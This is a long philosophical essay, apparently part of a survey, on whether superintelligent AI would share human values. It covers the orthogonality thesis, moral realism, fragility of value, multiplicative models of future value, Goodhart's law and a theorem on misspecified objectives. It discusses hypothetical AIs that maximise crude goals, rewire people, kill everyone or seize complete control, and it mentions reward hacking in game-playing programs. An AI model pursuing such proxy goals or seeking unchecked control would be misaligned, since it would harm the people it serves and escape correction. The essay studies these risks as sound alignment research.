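If the powerful will not always have self-interested reasons to treat others well, much depends on what they want for its own sake. Bostrom argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily make them want better things. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

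He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and claims that this skill can serve any goal. An agent could use it to cure malaria or, in one of his examples, to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. To reach the thesis, he also has to rule out that a very intelligent agent would learn something that changed its goals. For this he draws on Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes a bridge is unsafe will keep off it only if she also wants to avoid falling.

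Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume, and gives three ways it could be true even if beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves. An agent might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

The thesis has exceptions, which is why Bostrom says "more or less". A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself. He also says the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) whatever goal we like.

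A combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that Bostrom's paper is ambiguous between these claims. According to the post, some property of intelligence could conceivably predict some property of motivation reliably, just as mass turned out to predict gravitational force. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes only the weaker claim that skill at reasoning about means does not guarantee any particular final goal. Yudkowsky's own summary, quoted in a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, adds that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action right is thereby moved to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to know whether he agreed.

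### Whether reason leads to morality

The opposing view dates back at least to the philosophers Hume (1739) described in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, who thought that right and wrong are "the same to every rational being". If they are correct, a sufficiently rational alien or machine could discover that cruelty is wrong just as it could discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A moral realist therefore sees no reason to expect that a superintelligence would master every other subject but fail to master ethics.

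The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday, although he knows that pain hurts just as much on Tuesdays. Many people find this plainly irrational, and would expect a clearer thinker to see that the day doesn't affect how bad a pain is. A realist can add that neither does whose pain it is. People do revise their goals when they notice such things, so it would be odd if a vastly more intelligent mind never did.

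Bostrom replies that the man might still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants, and that intelligence in this sense does not require him to want sensible things. Even if fully rational agents always obeyed moral truths, an agent might be brilliant at planning but lack some other faculty needed to understand morality. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them, a large part of Bostrom's graph must be empty. That seems right if every sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp them. Bostrom's reply therefore depends on whether a mind could be generally intelligent and still completely fail to understand morality.

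In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung discusses an argument by Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other facts may depend on each other. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, a machine could not easily acquire one ability without the other.

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone else and even write the best papers on ethics. But if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to do what its papers recommended. It could reconsider its goal, but it would see no reason to give it up, because doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips.

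Moral realists can argue that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Olle Häggström's version of the argument, as Dung presents it, assumes that moral truths exist (realism), that minds can know them, and that knowing them motivates minds to follow them (internalism). In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism.

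Dung's main objection, which does not depend on these numbers, is that internalism offers little reassurance about how a machine would act. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and never feel the slightest inclination to follow it. An internalist will usually admit that such a person could exist, but will deny that she sincerely judges anything to be right or wrong, because a sincere judgement would have moved her. Internalism likewise implies that a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips was not making a real moral judgement.

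This is a strong reply to anyone who treats internalism as a truth about what words mean. Someone could instead hold that seeing what is bad about suffering changes what a mind wants, much as a person who witnesses a famine may never again be indifferent to hunger. But that is a causal claim, and it needs evidence from minds that did not start out with human sympathies. The change must also be strong enough to override the mind's other desires. *Against Coercion* (2026), which takes a hopeful view of moral realism, concedes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones.

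The same paper argues that an AI that found objective moral truths and followed them would do so whether or not its designers wanted it to. This bears on Yudkowsky's claim about inheritance, because the AI's good values would come from those truths, and a good future could therefore arise without inheriting its values from humanity.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen tries to argue from intelligence to ethics without assuming that moral truths exist. He starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what a paperclip is. It is unclear whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that could never hold paper because all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has been made into clips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the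 details of its own goal.

It is hard to explain how a machine could learn a new final goal. If it changes its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that people learn final goals by making their beliefs and desires fit together better. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we think he has learned something about what is worth wanting. Petersen thinks this coherence can guide such learning without itself being a goal.

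Coherence also has to extend over time. Petersen borrows Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who, like a character of Parfit's, doesn't care about pain she will suffer on a future Tuesday. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Her plans conflict with what she will later want, whereas a coherent agent would make plans that its future self could accept.

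A mind made of software can copy or divide itself, so there may be no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, and it would want both to carry on its goal. Petersen thinks it would then see that its designers had aimed it at their goals in the same way. A machine built to make paperclips would see that people want them for holding paper, so it would make useful ones and leave people alive to use them. Even if its designer were a mad scientist bent on revenge, the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It would end up trying to make everybody's goals cohere, which Petersen suggests is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

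The step backwards, from an agent to its ancestors, is the hardest to accept. An agent has an obvious reason to want its descendants to share its goals, because they will help to achieve them, but it has no similar reason to adopt its ancestors' goals. A woman who discovers that her parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm may still become a dentist. Petersen can reply that she already knows what she wants, whereas the machine is still finding out, and its designers' intentions are the best evidence of what its unfinished goal was meant to be. But this reply works only if the machine wants to know what they meant. Otherwise it could complete the goal in some other coherent way.

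Petersen recognises that coherence alone is not enough. He cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely, and this were enough to get a superintelligence going, he thinks we would still be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His summary of the argument contains six claims. If they were independent, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent for all six to have a 30 per cent chance of being true.

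### Evidence from existing machines

Present-day AI offers some evidence about how knowledge and motivation are related. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn human values along with human knowledge. They produce plausible continuations of text, and most people who write about paperclip factories do not suggest using human flesh as a raw material. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise argues that language models already show a good grasp of morality, so we cannot simply assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive one.

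This is good evidence about knowledge and some evidence about default behaviour. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do under pressure to achieve something else. Dung notes that developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for particular results. Developers can use this method to make a system pursue almost any reward, however silly. For example, some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles for ever.

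Heylighen agrees that pressure to maximise a single measure would encourage such shortcuts, but he doubts that a single-minded maximiser could be very capable. Even a 500-word answer using a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to check, so he argues that an intelligent system needs a rich set of values to judge what is relevant. But this does not rule out a system that uses what it has learned to think of a few promising plans, then picks the one that yields the most paperclips.

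Even if Heylighen is right, language models would not be evidence that reason alone leads to morality, because they learned their values from human writing. In that respect, his argument fits Yudkowsky's view that good values have to come from somewhere.

Even if a mind could be both brilliant and heartless, defenders of the orthogonality thesis also have to show how often people would build one, because Yudkowsky's prediction depends on that. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle the full range of complex real-world tasks from any reward at all. If only certain rewards would work, a machine able to run a civilisation might be limited in what it could want, though nobody has shown that those limits would make it care about anyone else.

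## Whether losing one value would empty the rest

Suppose that a powerful machine did care about others and shared nearly everything else people value, but its designers had left out one thing. Yudkowsky thinks that for some omissions the future would contain almost nothing of worth, rather than being only slightly worse than the one the designers wanted. This is a separate claim from his view that human values are complicated, though the two are easy to confuse.

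### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the claim that what people want for its own sake has many parts and no short description. The technical version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A string of a million ones has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure, justice and a good reputation. Some of these help to produce others; for example, people are often happier when they are freer. But a powerful enough machine that aimed only to maximise happiness would have more direct methods than setting people free, such as filling the world with brains and turning their happiness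 up as far as it would go.

Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core, a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Brains that evolved to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes could later work out general relativity because both tasks relied on that core. If values have no such core, a machine that behaves well in many familiar situations may still go wrong in a new one.

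Yudkowsky also has a general reason for distrusting formulas that reduce all values to one, which is that most long strings of data have no shorter description. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 bytes but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ descriptions of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one string in 10²⁴ can be shortened by ten bytes or more. (He gives the much looser limit of one in 1,024, which is roughly right for a saving of ten bits.) This is limited evidence about human values, because they weren't drawn at random. The digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program can print them, and a hedonist thinks that our many wishes likewise come down to pleasure.

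Fragility of value is the claim that leaving out or slightly altering some parts of value can remove most of the worth of a strongly optimised future. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares this to dialling Yudkowsky's phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to him.

Something can be complex without being fragile. A library of a million books is complex but hardly worse for losing one, while a phone number is short but useless with one wrong digit. Yudkowsky therefore treats fragility as a separate claim, and suggests that a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of happiness might produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. Whether human values are more like the library or the phone number depends on how they combine as well as how many there are.

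### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky says in his 2009 post on Read the Sequences that a full defence would draw on three quarters of what he had written for the blog. The argument can nevertheless be put in five steps:

1. People value several things for their own sake, and an agent could care about some of them without caring about the others.
2. Valuable things appear because an agent that values them acts to bring them about.
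3. Some of these things are vital, in the sense that a future without any one of them would be worth almost nothing, however much it had of the rest.
4. Agents whose values did not come from human beings would very probably fail to value at least one vital thing, and would have no reason to restore it.
5. A future shaped by such agents would therefore very probably be worth almost nothing.

He qualifies this: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". More than one possible loss would destroy all value, but a civilisation that stopped caring about reputation, for example, might be only slightly worse off.

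The more values are vital, the more detailed the inheritance must be. If each has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the distant future, independently of the others, the chance that all of them survive is about 73 per cent for three values and about 4 per cent for thirty. Yudkowsky describes three fatal losses without saying how many others there are.

### A mind without boredom

One of his examples is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, and replays a single superb experience until the end of time. MIRI suggests that aliens who shared almost all our other values could end up in much the same state if they were just far harder to bore than we are.

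How much would be lost depends on how much value each repetition of an experience adds. If the first experience is worth 1 and each repetition adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2, however long the universe lasts, and Yudkowsky is right that the future would be almost empty of value. If every repetition instead adds 0.9, a billion repetitions are worth only about a tenth less than a billion new experiences.

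Some people see no loss at all in endlessly repeating the best experiences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that various friends of his accept such repetition, though he admits that his social circles are unusual.

Such a mind also might not get stuck. If it wanted to understand the world, it would have to learn new things, which it couldn't do by repeating the same experience. Curiosity might therefore partly make up for the lack of boredom. Yudkowsky could reply that the mind has limited resources to divide between discovery and the replay. If the replay never lost its appeal, and always appealed more than the discovery the mind could have made instead, the mind would choose the replay every time. So his example works best if the mind lacks boredom and also cares only moderately about knowledge.

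### A mind with the feeling but not the fact

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. He says this mind has become its own experience machine, feeling that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend when it has done none of these things.

The phrase comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Many of us would refuse to plug in, which suggests that we want to do things, such as write a great novel, and not just feel as if we had done them.

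But a refusal does not show that life in the tank would be nearly worthless. A woman might refuse because her children need her, or because she thinks the tank would give her a life two thirds as good as her own. Nozick has to show only that something besides experience matters to us, while Yudkowsky has to defend the much stronger claim that if that were missing, hardly anything else would matter.

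His example also removes more than truth. He calls the resulting future boring and repetitive because the mind only feels that its experiences are new. Suppose instead that the experiences did vary and thousands of people shared the simulated world. They could have real conversations, make real friends and prove real theorems. The mountains would still be fake, and some people would mind that a great deal, but it is hard to see why everything else in their lives would become worthless.

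### A discoverer with no consciousness

In the remaining example, a machine makes genuine discoveries, but neither it nor anyone else is conscious. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this is possible, but he thinks a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when the missing value is consciousness. A hedonist would readily agree that losing it would empty the rest, and so would most people who value knowledge or friendship, since they want somebody to have them. But someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter could count the preferences of an unconscious machine, and Carlsmith knows a few people who doubt that consciousness is so closely tied to moral importance. Although this is Yudkowsky's best example of a fatal loss, hardly anyone would call the loss of all consciousness a small change, so it is a poor example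 of getting human values slightly wrong.

In the other two examples, each side may object to the future the other prefers. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future full of "happiness machines" that live in bliss without autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves may see almost nothing of value in it. A hedonist may deplore a future of striving, learning and love, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

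### Getting values slightly wrong

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are special cases of slightly different values, an objection Carlsmith takes up. Each example removes a whole value, but an heir to human values might have all of them and only get the proportions a little wrong.

Giving a value the wrong weight can do far less harm than leaving it out. Suppose a civilisation divides its resources between company and knowledge, and the true value of the result is the share spent on one multiplied by the share spent on the other. An even split is best and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If its rulers give company 20 per cent too much weight, so that they maximise company¹·² × knowledge, they will spend about 54.5 per cent on company and 45.5 per cent on knowledge. The true value is then about 0.248, less than 1 per cent below the best. If they leave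 out knowledge and spend everything on company, the true value is zero.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that the rulers might be wrong about what company is. He imagines someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and later a person in a perfect simulation whose friends are hallucinations. Each proposal fits everything the AI has learned so far. A civilisation that valued company as much as it should, but was satisfied with imaginary friends, would have no company at all. A small mistake in a definition can therefore do as much damage as leaving the value out, at least when a counterfeit is easier to produce than the real thing.

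### Four claims called fragility

Carlsmith's essay helps separate several claims that people tend to discuss under one name. The most modest is that losing any one of a few particular values would leave the rest worthless, which Yudkowsky's examples are meant to show.

A much bolder claim is that almost any small difference in values leads to a worthless future if a powerful agent pursues those values hard enough. Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that usually tracks what we want stops tracking it at the extremes. He does not consider the argument airtight, since its defenders still have to explain when and why this happens. If the argument held without limits, other people's values would also be dangerous to us, because no two people have exactly the same values.

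Whether agents would agree after long reflection is another separate question. Two people who disagree about repetition today might eventually come to the same view. They would then have nothing to fear from each other, however fragile value is. Carlsmith calls strong convergence of this kind a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Finally, Yudkowsky's prediction depends on some agent optimising for its values. Carlsmith observes that people manage to live together partly because laws, incentives and rival powers prevent any one of them from controlling everything. If later agents were constrained in the same way, slight differences in their values might do only slight harm. The prediction is therefore most likely to hold where a single agent gains complete control and pushes its values to the limit.

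### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a related conclusion that does not depend on the loss of any single value. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They ask how often a civilisation would reach a mostly great future if nobody tried particularly hard to work out what was best and bring it about.

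They test the optimistic answer on what they call a common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Many of us would consider this about as good as things could get.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society that seems good to its inhabitants could still contain an enormous mistake. If a larger population of happy people is better, a society confined to one solar system may have missed nearly all of what it could have achieved. The inhabitants might own digital minds that deserve rights, or might give such minds the vote and soon lose control to them. They might ban the best experiences, as most countries now ban recreational drugs. History gives some reason to worry that the inhabitants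 would not see these as mistakes, since slavery and the subjugation of women lasted for centuries in societies where the wrong was often not obvious, even to the victims.

The essay uses a toy model to show how such mistakes could combine. In it, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. The value is 0.034 at the 75th percentile and 0.48 at the 99.9th.

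Suppose we take 0.48 as the top and ask how many futures reach half of it, or 0.24. Only about 1.5 per cent do. A future that scores 0.75 on all five factors just misses, because 0.75⁵ is about 0.237. (At the 99.99th percentile, which is the essay's official definition of the best feasible future, the top is about 0.64 and only about 0.6 per cent of futures reach half of it.)

Averaging the same five factors instead of multiplying them gives a 99.9th percentile of about 0.87, and about 69 per cent of futures reach half of that. A civilisation that scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth would have an average of 0.73 but a product of 0.03. The pessimistic result therefore comes from multiplying, and anyone who finds it persuasive needs a reason to think that value is a product of these factors.

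Multiplying is clearly right in some cases. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the number of people times their average well-being, so if either is close to zero, the other hardly matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person's life. Someone may have money, friends and good work but suffer from severe depression, and her well-being may be closer to an average person's than to the luckiest person's. This suggests that one serious problem can remove much of the value of the rest. But an average life is still well worth living, whereas in the model a factor close to zero removes nearly all the value. Other goods seem to add value more independently. A civilisation without music would be missing something wonderful, but its justice and friendships would not be worth much less.

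The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and well-being. In the extreme case, where all five factors always take the same value, about 13 per cent of futures reach half of the 99.9th percentile. This is still a small minority, but more than eight times as many as before.

A more serious problem is that the factors cannot fall below zero, although some futures would be worse than nothing. Simply allowing negative numbers would not fix the model. If cruelty and misery each scored −0.5, their product would be +0.25, and a future with both would count as good. One remedy is to let a single factor, such as average well-being, be negative and keep the others positive. Success on some of the other factors could then do harm, since a larger population would make a miserable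 civilisation worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for futures of negative value elsewhere in their essay, and including them here would leave great futures as rare as before.

### Fussy and easygoing views

The toy model does not show which moral views are so demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if it implies that mostly great futures are very unlikely, say below 1 per cent, when nobody makes a special effort to bring about the best outcome. A view is "easygoing" to the extent that it implies such futures are likely. They argue that nearly every plausible view is fussy.

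If the possible value of the future has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources available, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Filling every galaxy might not be enough either, because some uses of resources may be vastly better than others. As evidence, the essay mentions a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is suggestive at best, since intensity is not the same as value and the minds of the distant future may differ from those of the respondents.

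If value has an upper limit, a civilisation might be able to approach it without using all its resources, but this depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the universe as a whole, human beings can probably make only a tiny difference to the total, because the universe is likely to contain a vast number of other civilisations. Even a curve that eventually levels off is almost straight over such a short stretch, so in practice value would again rise in proportion to resources.

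The limit could apply instead to the difference that humanity makes. In that case the result depends on how good and bad things combine. A simple formula, x/(x + 1), can illustrate this. It gives the value of x flourishing star systems, rising from 0.5 for one system towards a limit of 1, and the same formula can measure the badness of x miserable systems. There are two ways to combine them:

- Separately: work out the value of the good and the badness of the bad, then subtract. Ten flourishing systems and one miserable one are worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41.
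- Jointly: subtract the miserable systems from the flourishing ones first, then apply the formula. The same future is worth 9/10, or 0.9.

A future with five flourishing systems and no miserable ones is worth 5/6, or about 0.83, whichever way we count. It is better than the mixed future if we count separately, and worse if we count jointly.

Counting good and bad separately makes the view fussy about suffering. If a future contains 10²² flourishing star systems and two miserable ones, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad −2/3, so the whole future is worth only about a third of the best. With just one miserable system, it is worth 0.5, the same as a future with a single flourishing system and nothing else. This result is strange enough to count against the view, and someone who started out easygoing might give up separate counting rather than accept it.

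Counting good and bad jointly produces the one kind of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept as easygoing, provided that the limit is low and applies only to the difference humanity makes. They consider this view implausible because it implies that a million galaxies of good exactly balanced by a million galaxies of bad would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the total mostly great. If there is no comparable limit on how bad things can get, a small risk of a terrible future could also outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view might favour extinction.

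The survey covers a wide range of views, but only those that rank every pair of prospects and obey the standard rules for choosing under uncertainty. It leaves out the view that some great futures cannot be compared. Someone who holds that view might refuse to say that the common-sense utopia achieves only a small fraction of the best, and the argument gives her no particular reason to change her mind.

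### Many agents with different values

Value might be less fragile if no single agent controlled everything. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay points out that every newborn adds someone whose values differ from ours and reduces our share of power. Yet he doubts we would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He thinks the same could be true if many of the newcomers were AIs, as long as they were not warlike and did not unite against us.

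Repeated dealings can keep agents cooperating even when their values differ. Having more agents also makes it more likely that at least one of them will care about something the rest have forgotten. Suppose that five agents receive equal shares of the universe and only one has good values. If value is proportional to resources, this division guarantees a fifth of the value of the best future. If one of the five were instead chosen at random to rule the whole universe, there would be a one-in-five chance of getting all of that value and a four-in-five chance of getting none. The expected value is the same, but dividing the universe removes the risk of losing everything.

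This works only if one of the five has good values. Carlsmith imagines a future shared among machines that maximise things such as staples and drawing pins. Even if they traded peacefully for ever, we would have no more reason to be pleased than if one of them had won. He concludes that agents with good values need not rule, but they need enough power to protect those values. Having several agents could also help if they cared about one another's freedom, but then each would already have one of the values we wanted to preserve.

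### Far from the best but still very good

Even if most futures fall far short of the best, they may be very good. If value is proportional to resources, a future worth 3 per cent of the best would be as good as the ideal use of 600 million galaxies. The product model does not support Yudkowsky's prediction of a future whose loss nobody would mourn. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures that miss most of the possible value would be wonderful in absolute terms.

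They insist that the percentages have practical consequences, because they define value by the gambles that a view recommends. If a future is worth 3 per cent of the best, then a 4 per cent chance of the best and a 96 per cent chance of extinction would be better than that future for certain. This gamble would appal most people, who could take their reaction as evidence that the certain future is worth much more than 3 per cent.

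Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that their view is not intuitively obvious, but they suspect that our idea of a nearly perfect life changes as our lives improve. People often think that one more success would make their lives nearly perfect, then achieve it and want something else. The inhabitants of a common-sense utopia might look back on our idea of perfection in the same way. That may be true, but people could equally want more because they are bad at noticing when their lives are already very good.

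Someone unsure which moral view is right has to decide how much weight to give each, and in the essay's example the method they use changes which of two plans is better. The cautious plan offers a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The bold plan offers a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. If we assume that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on every view, the cautious plan is far better, and the bold one is worse than extinction. If we instead compare the views in pairs, matching them where they seem to agree, the bold plan is much better.

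## What happens when a civilisation maximises a crude objective

A crude objective gives weight to one or a few things and ignores the rest of what matters. Maximising paperclips is the easiest example to reject, because nobody thinks paperclips are the purpose of civilisation. Maximising smiles is a slightly better objective, because people usually smile when they are pleased. Someone might therefore reward a machine for making people smile, but the machine could earn the same reward by fixing their faces in position.

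Economic output is a more plausible objective because it pays for hospitals and holidays, but we want it mainly as a means to such things. Output could keep rising after the last human customer had died, if automated factories went on selling parts to one another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple environment in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment.

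Satisfied preferences and pleasure are harder to fault, because some philosophers think one or the other is all that matters. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine giving such theories to an unstoppable genie, which will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles we give it, throughout the universe and forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told. The genie takes every instruction literally and has the power to use methods nobody expected.

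If we asked the genie to satisfy human desires, it might rewire our brains so that we wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. This would be easier than building a utopia, because people's desires conflict. Two runners cannot both win the same race, and one person may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If we asked the genie to minimise suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. A rule against harming people would give it no guidance when every option, including doing nothing, harmed somebody.

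If the genie were told to maximise pleasure, its actions would depend on how pleasure was defined. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain parts of the brain add to sensations. In that case, the genie could add as much gloss as possible to the sensation of lying still. If pleasure meant any reward signal, the genie could fill the universe with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set as high as possible.

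Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot predict exactly what such a machine would do. The genie's literalness also looks less realistic now that language models usually understand what a request means, although a machine could understand what we had hoped for without pursuing it. This leaves the question of why a goal that serves us well in ordinary life would lead to such strange results.

### Goodhart's law

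In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

Suppose a visitor to a large city picks a restaurant by its online score. The city has 1,000 restaurants, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 10, and most scores are within a point of the true quality. But the worst restaurant has found a fault in the website that gives it a score of 30. The correlation between score and quality is still about 0.93. A visitor who avoids low scores will eat well, but one who picks the highest score will end up at the worst restaurant. This is the extreme form of Goodhart's law, in which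 a measure that tracks value among familiar options can stop tracking it among the options that a powerful search finds.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a measure as the true goal plus an error, and show that the result of maximising the measure depends on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure higher becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If very large errors are fairly common, they suggest choosing from a group no narrower than roughly the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. That is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Choosing safely from the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995.

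Errors that follow a bell curve are far less dangerous. For these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit of exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² = 1/ρ² − 1. If the correlation ρ is 0.99, the measure should remain informative until we seek the best option in about fifty billion.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the measure gradually stops distinguishing between the top options but the goal keeps rising. For example, if the goal and the error follow independent bell curves and the goal has four times the variance, about four fifths of any extreme score comes from the goal rather than the error. But the paper also constructs a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, so raising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

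Goodhart's law is therefore a warning, not a strict law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a measure correlates with a goal among familiar outcomes, maximising the measure may not maximise the goal. It also notes that not every measure becomes harmful when maximised. Anyone who uses the law to predict an empty future has to explain why a powerful search would find the outcomes where the measure is most wrong.

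### Two goods and one planner

A crude objective can also do damage when everything is measured correctly, because resources are scarce. Suppose a town has 100 units of resources. It uses 10 for housing and 10 for medicine, and the other 80 are idle. A planner who counts only housing first puts the idle units into housing, which brings it to 90, and then moves medicine's 10 units there as well.

What this does to the town depends on how the two goods combine. The table compares three possibilities and adds an even split, which the planner never considers. (Only the figures within a row are comparable.)

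| Value of the two goods | Start (10 and 10) | Idle units used (90 and 10) | Medicine stripped (100 and 0) | Even split (50 and 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 6.3 | 12.6 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Product | 100 | 900 | 0 | 2,500 |

While idle units remain, every extra unit of housing makes the town better off on all three rules. An inspector who visited when housing had 20, 50 and 90 units would have found that both the planner's figures and the town's welfare had risen each time. Once the idle units run out, the planner pursues the same goal by taking units the town needs elsewhere. His early success is therefore no evidence that it is safe to let him continue.

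The size of the loss depends greatly on how the goods combine into value. If the goods simply add up, stripping medicine causes no loss. If we add their square roots instead, so that each further unit of a good adds less value than the last, the town falls below its peak but is still better off than when it started. If value is the product of the goods, as in the model that Moorhouse and MacAskill use, the planner ruins the town.

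### The theorem behind the example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which first appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020. They begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world. She wants more of each, but increasing any of them uses up shared resources, and each has a lowest possible level. She gives a robot a goal that rewards increases in some attributes and omits the others. The robot then pursues that goal as far as resources allow.

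If the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every attribute left out of the robot's goal will be at its lowest level. The proof is that if one of them were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the goal includes, and score better.

This need not be a disaster, as the town with square roots shows, but the main theorem identifies when it must be. Suppose that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or bad. (In mathematical terms, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set.) Then the robot will eventually push the world below any given level of value, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds, roughly, when values and resource requirements add up across attributes and each attribute has diminishing returns, so that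 a further unit of resources eventually adds almost no value. In the town, medicine could fall only to zero, which limited the damage, but if sickness could get worse without limit, no amount of housing would make up for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of what they see and the well-being of the community, but they reward the recommendation system for only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it started.

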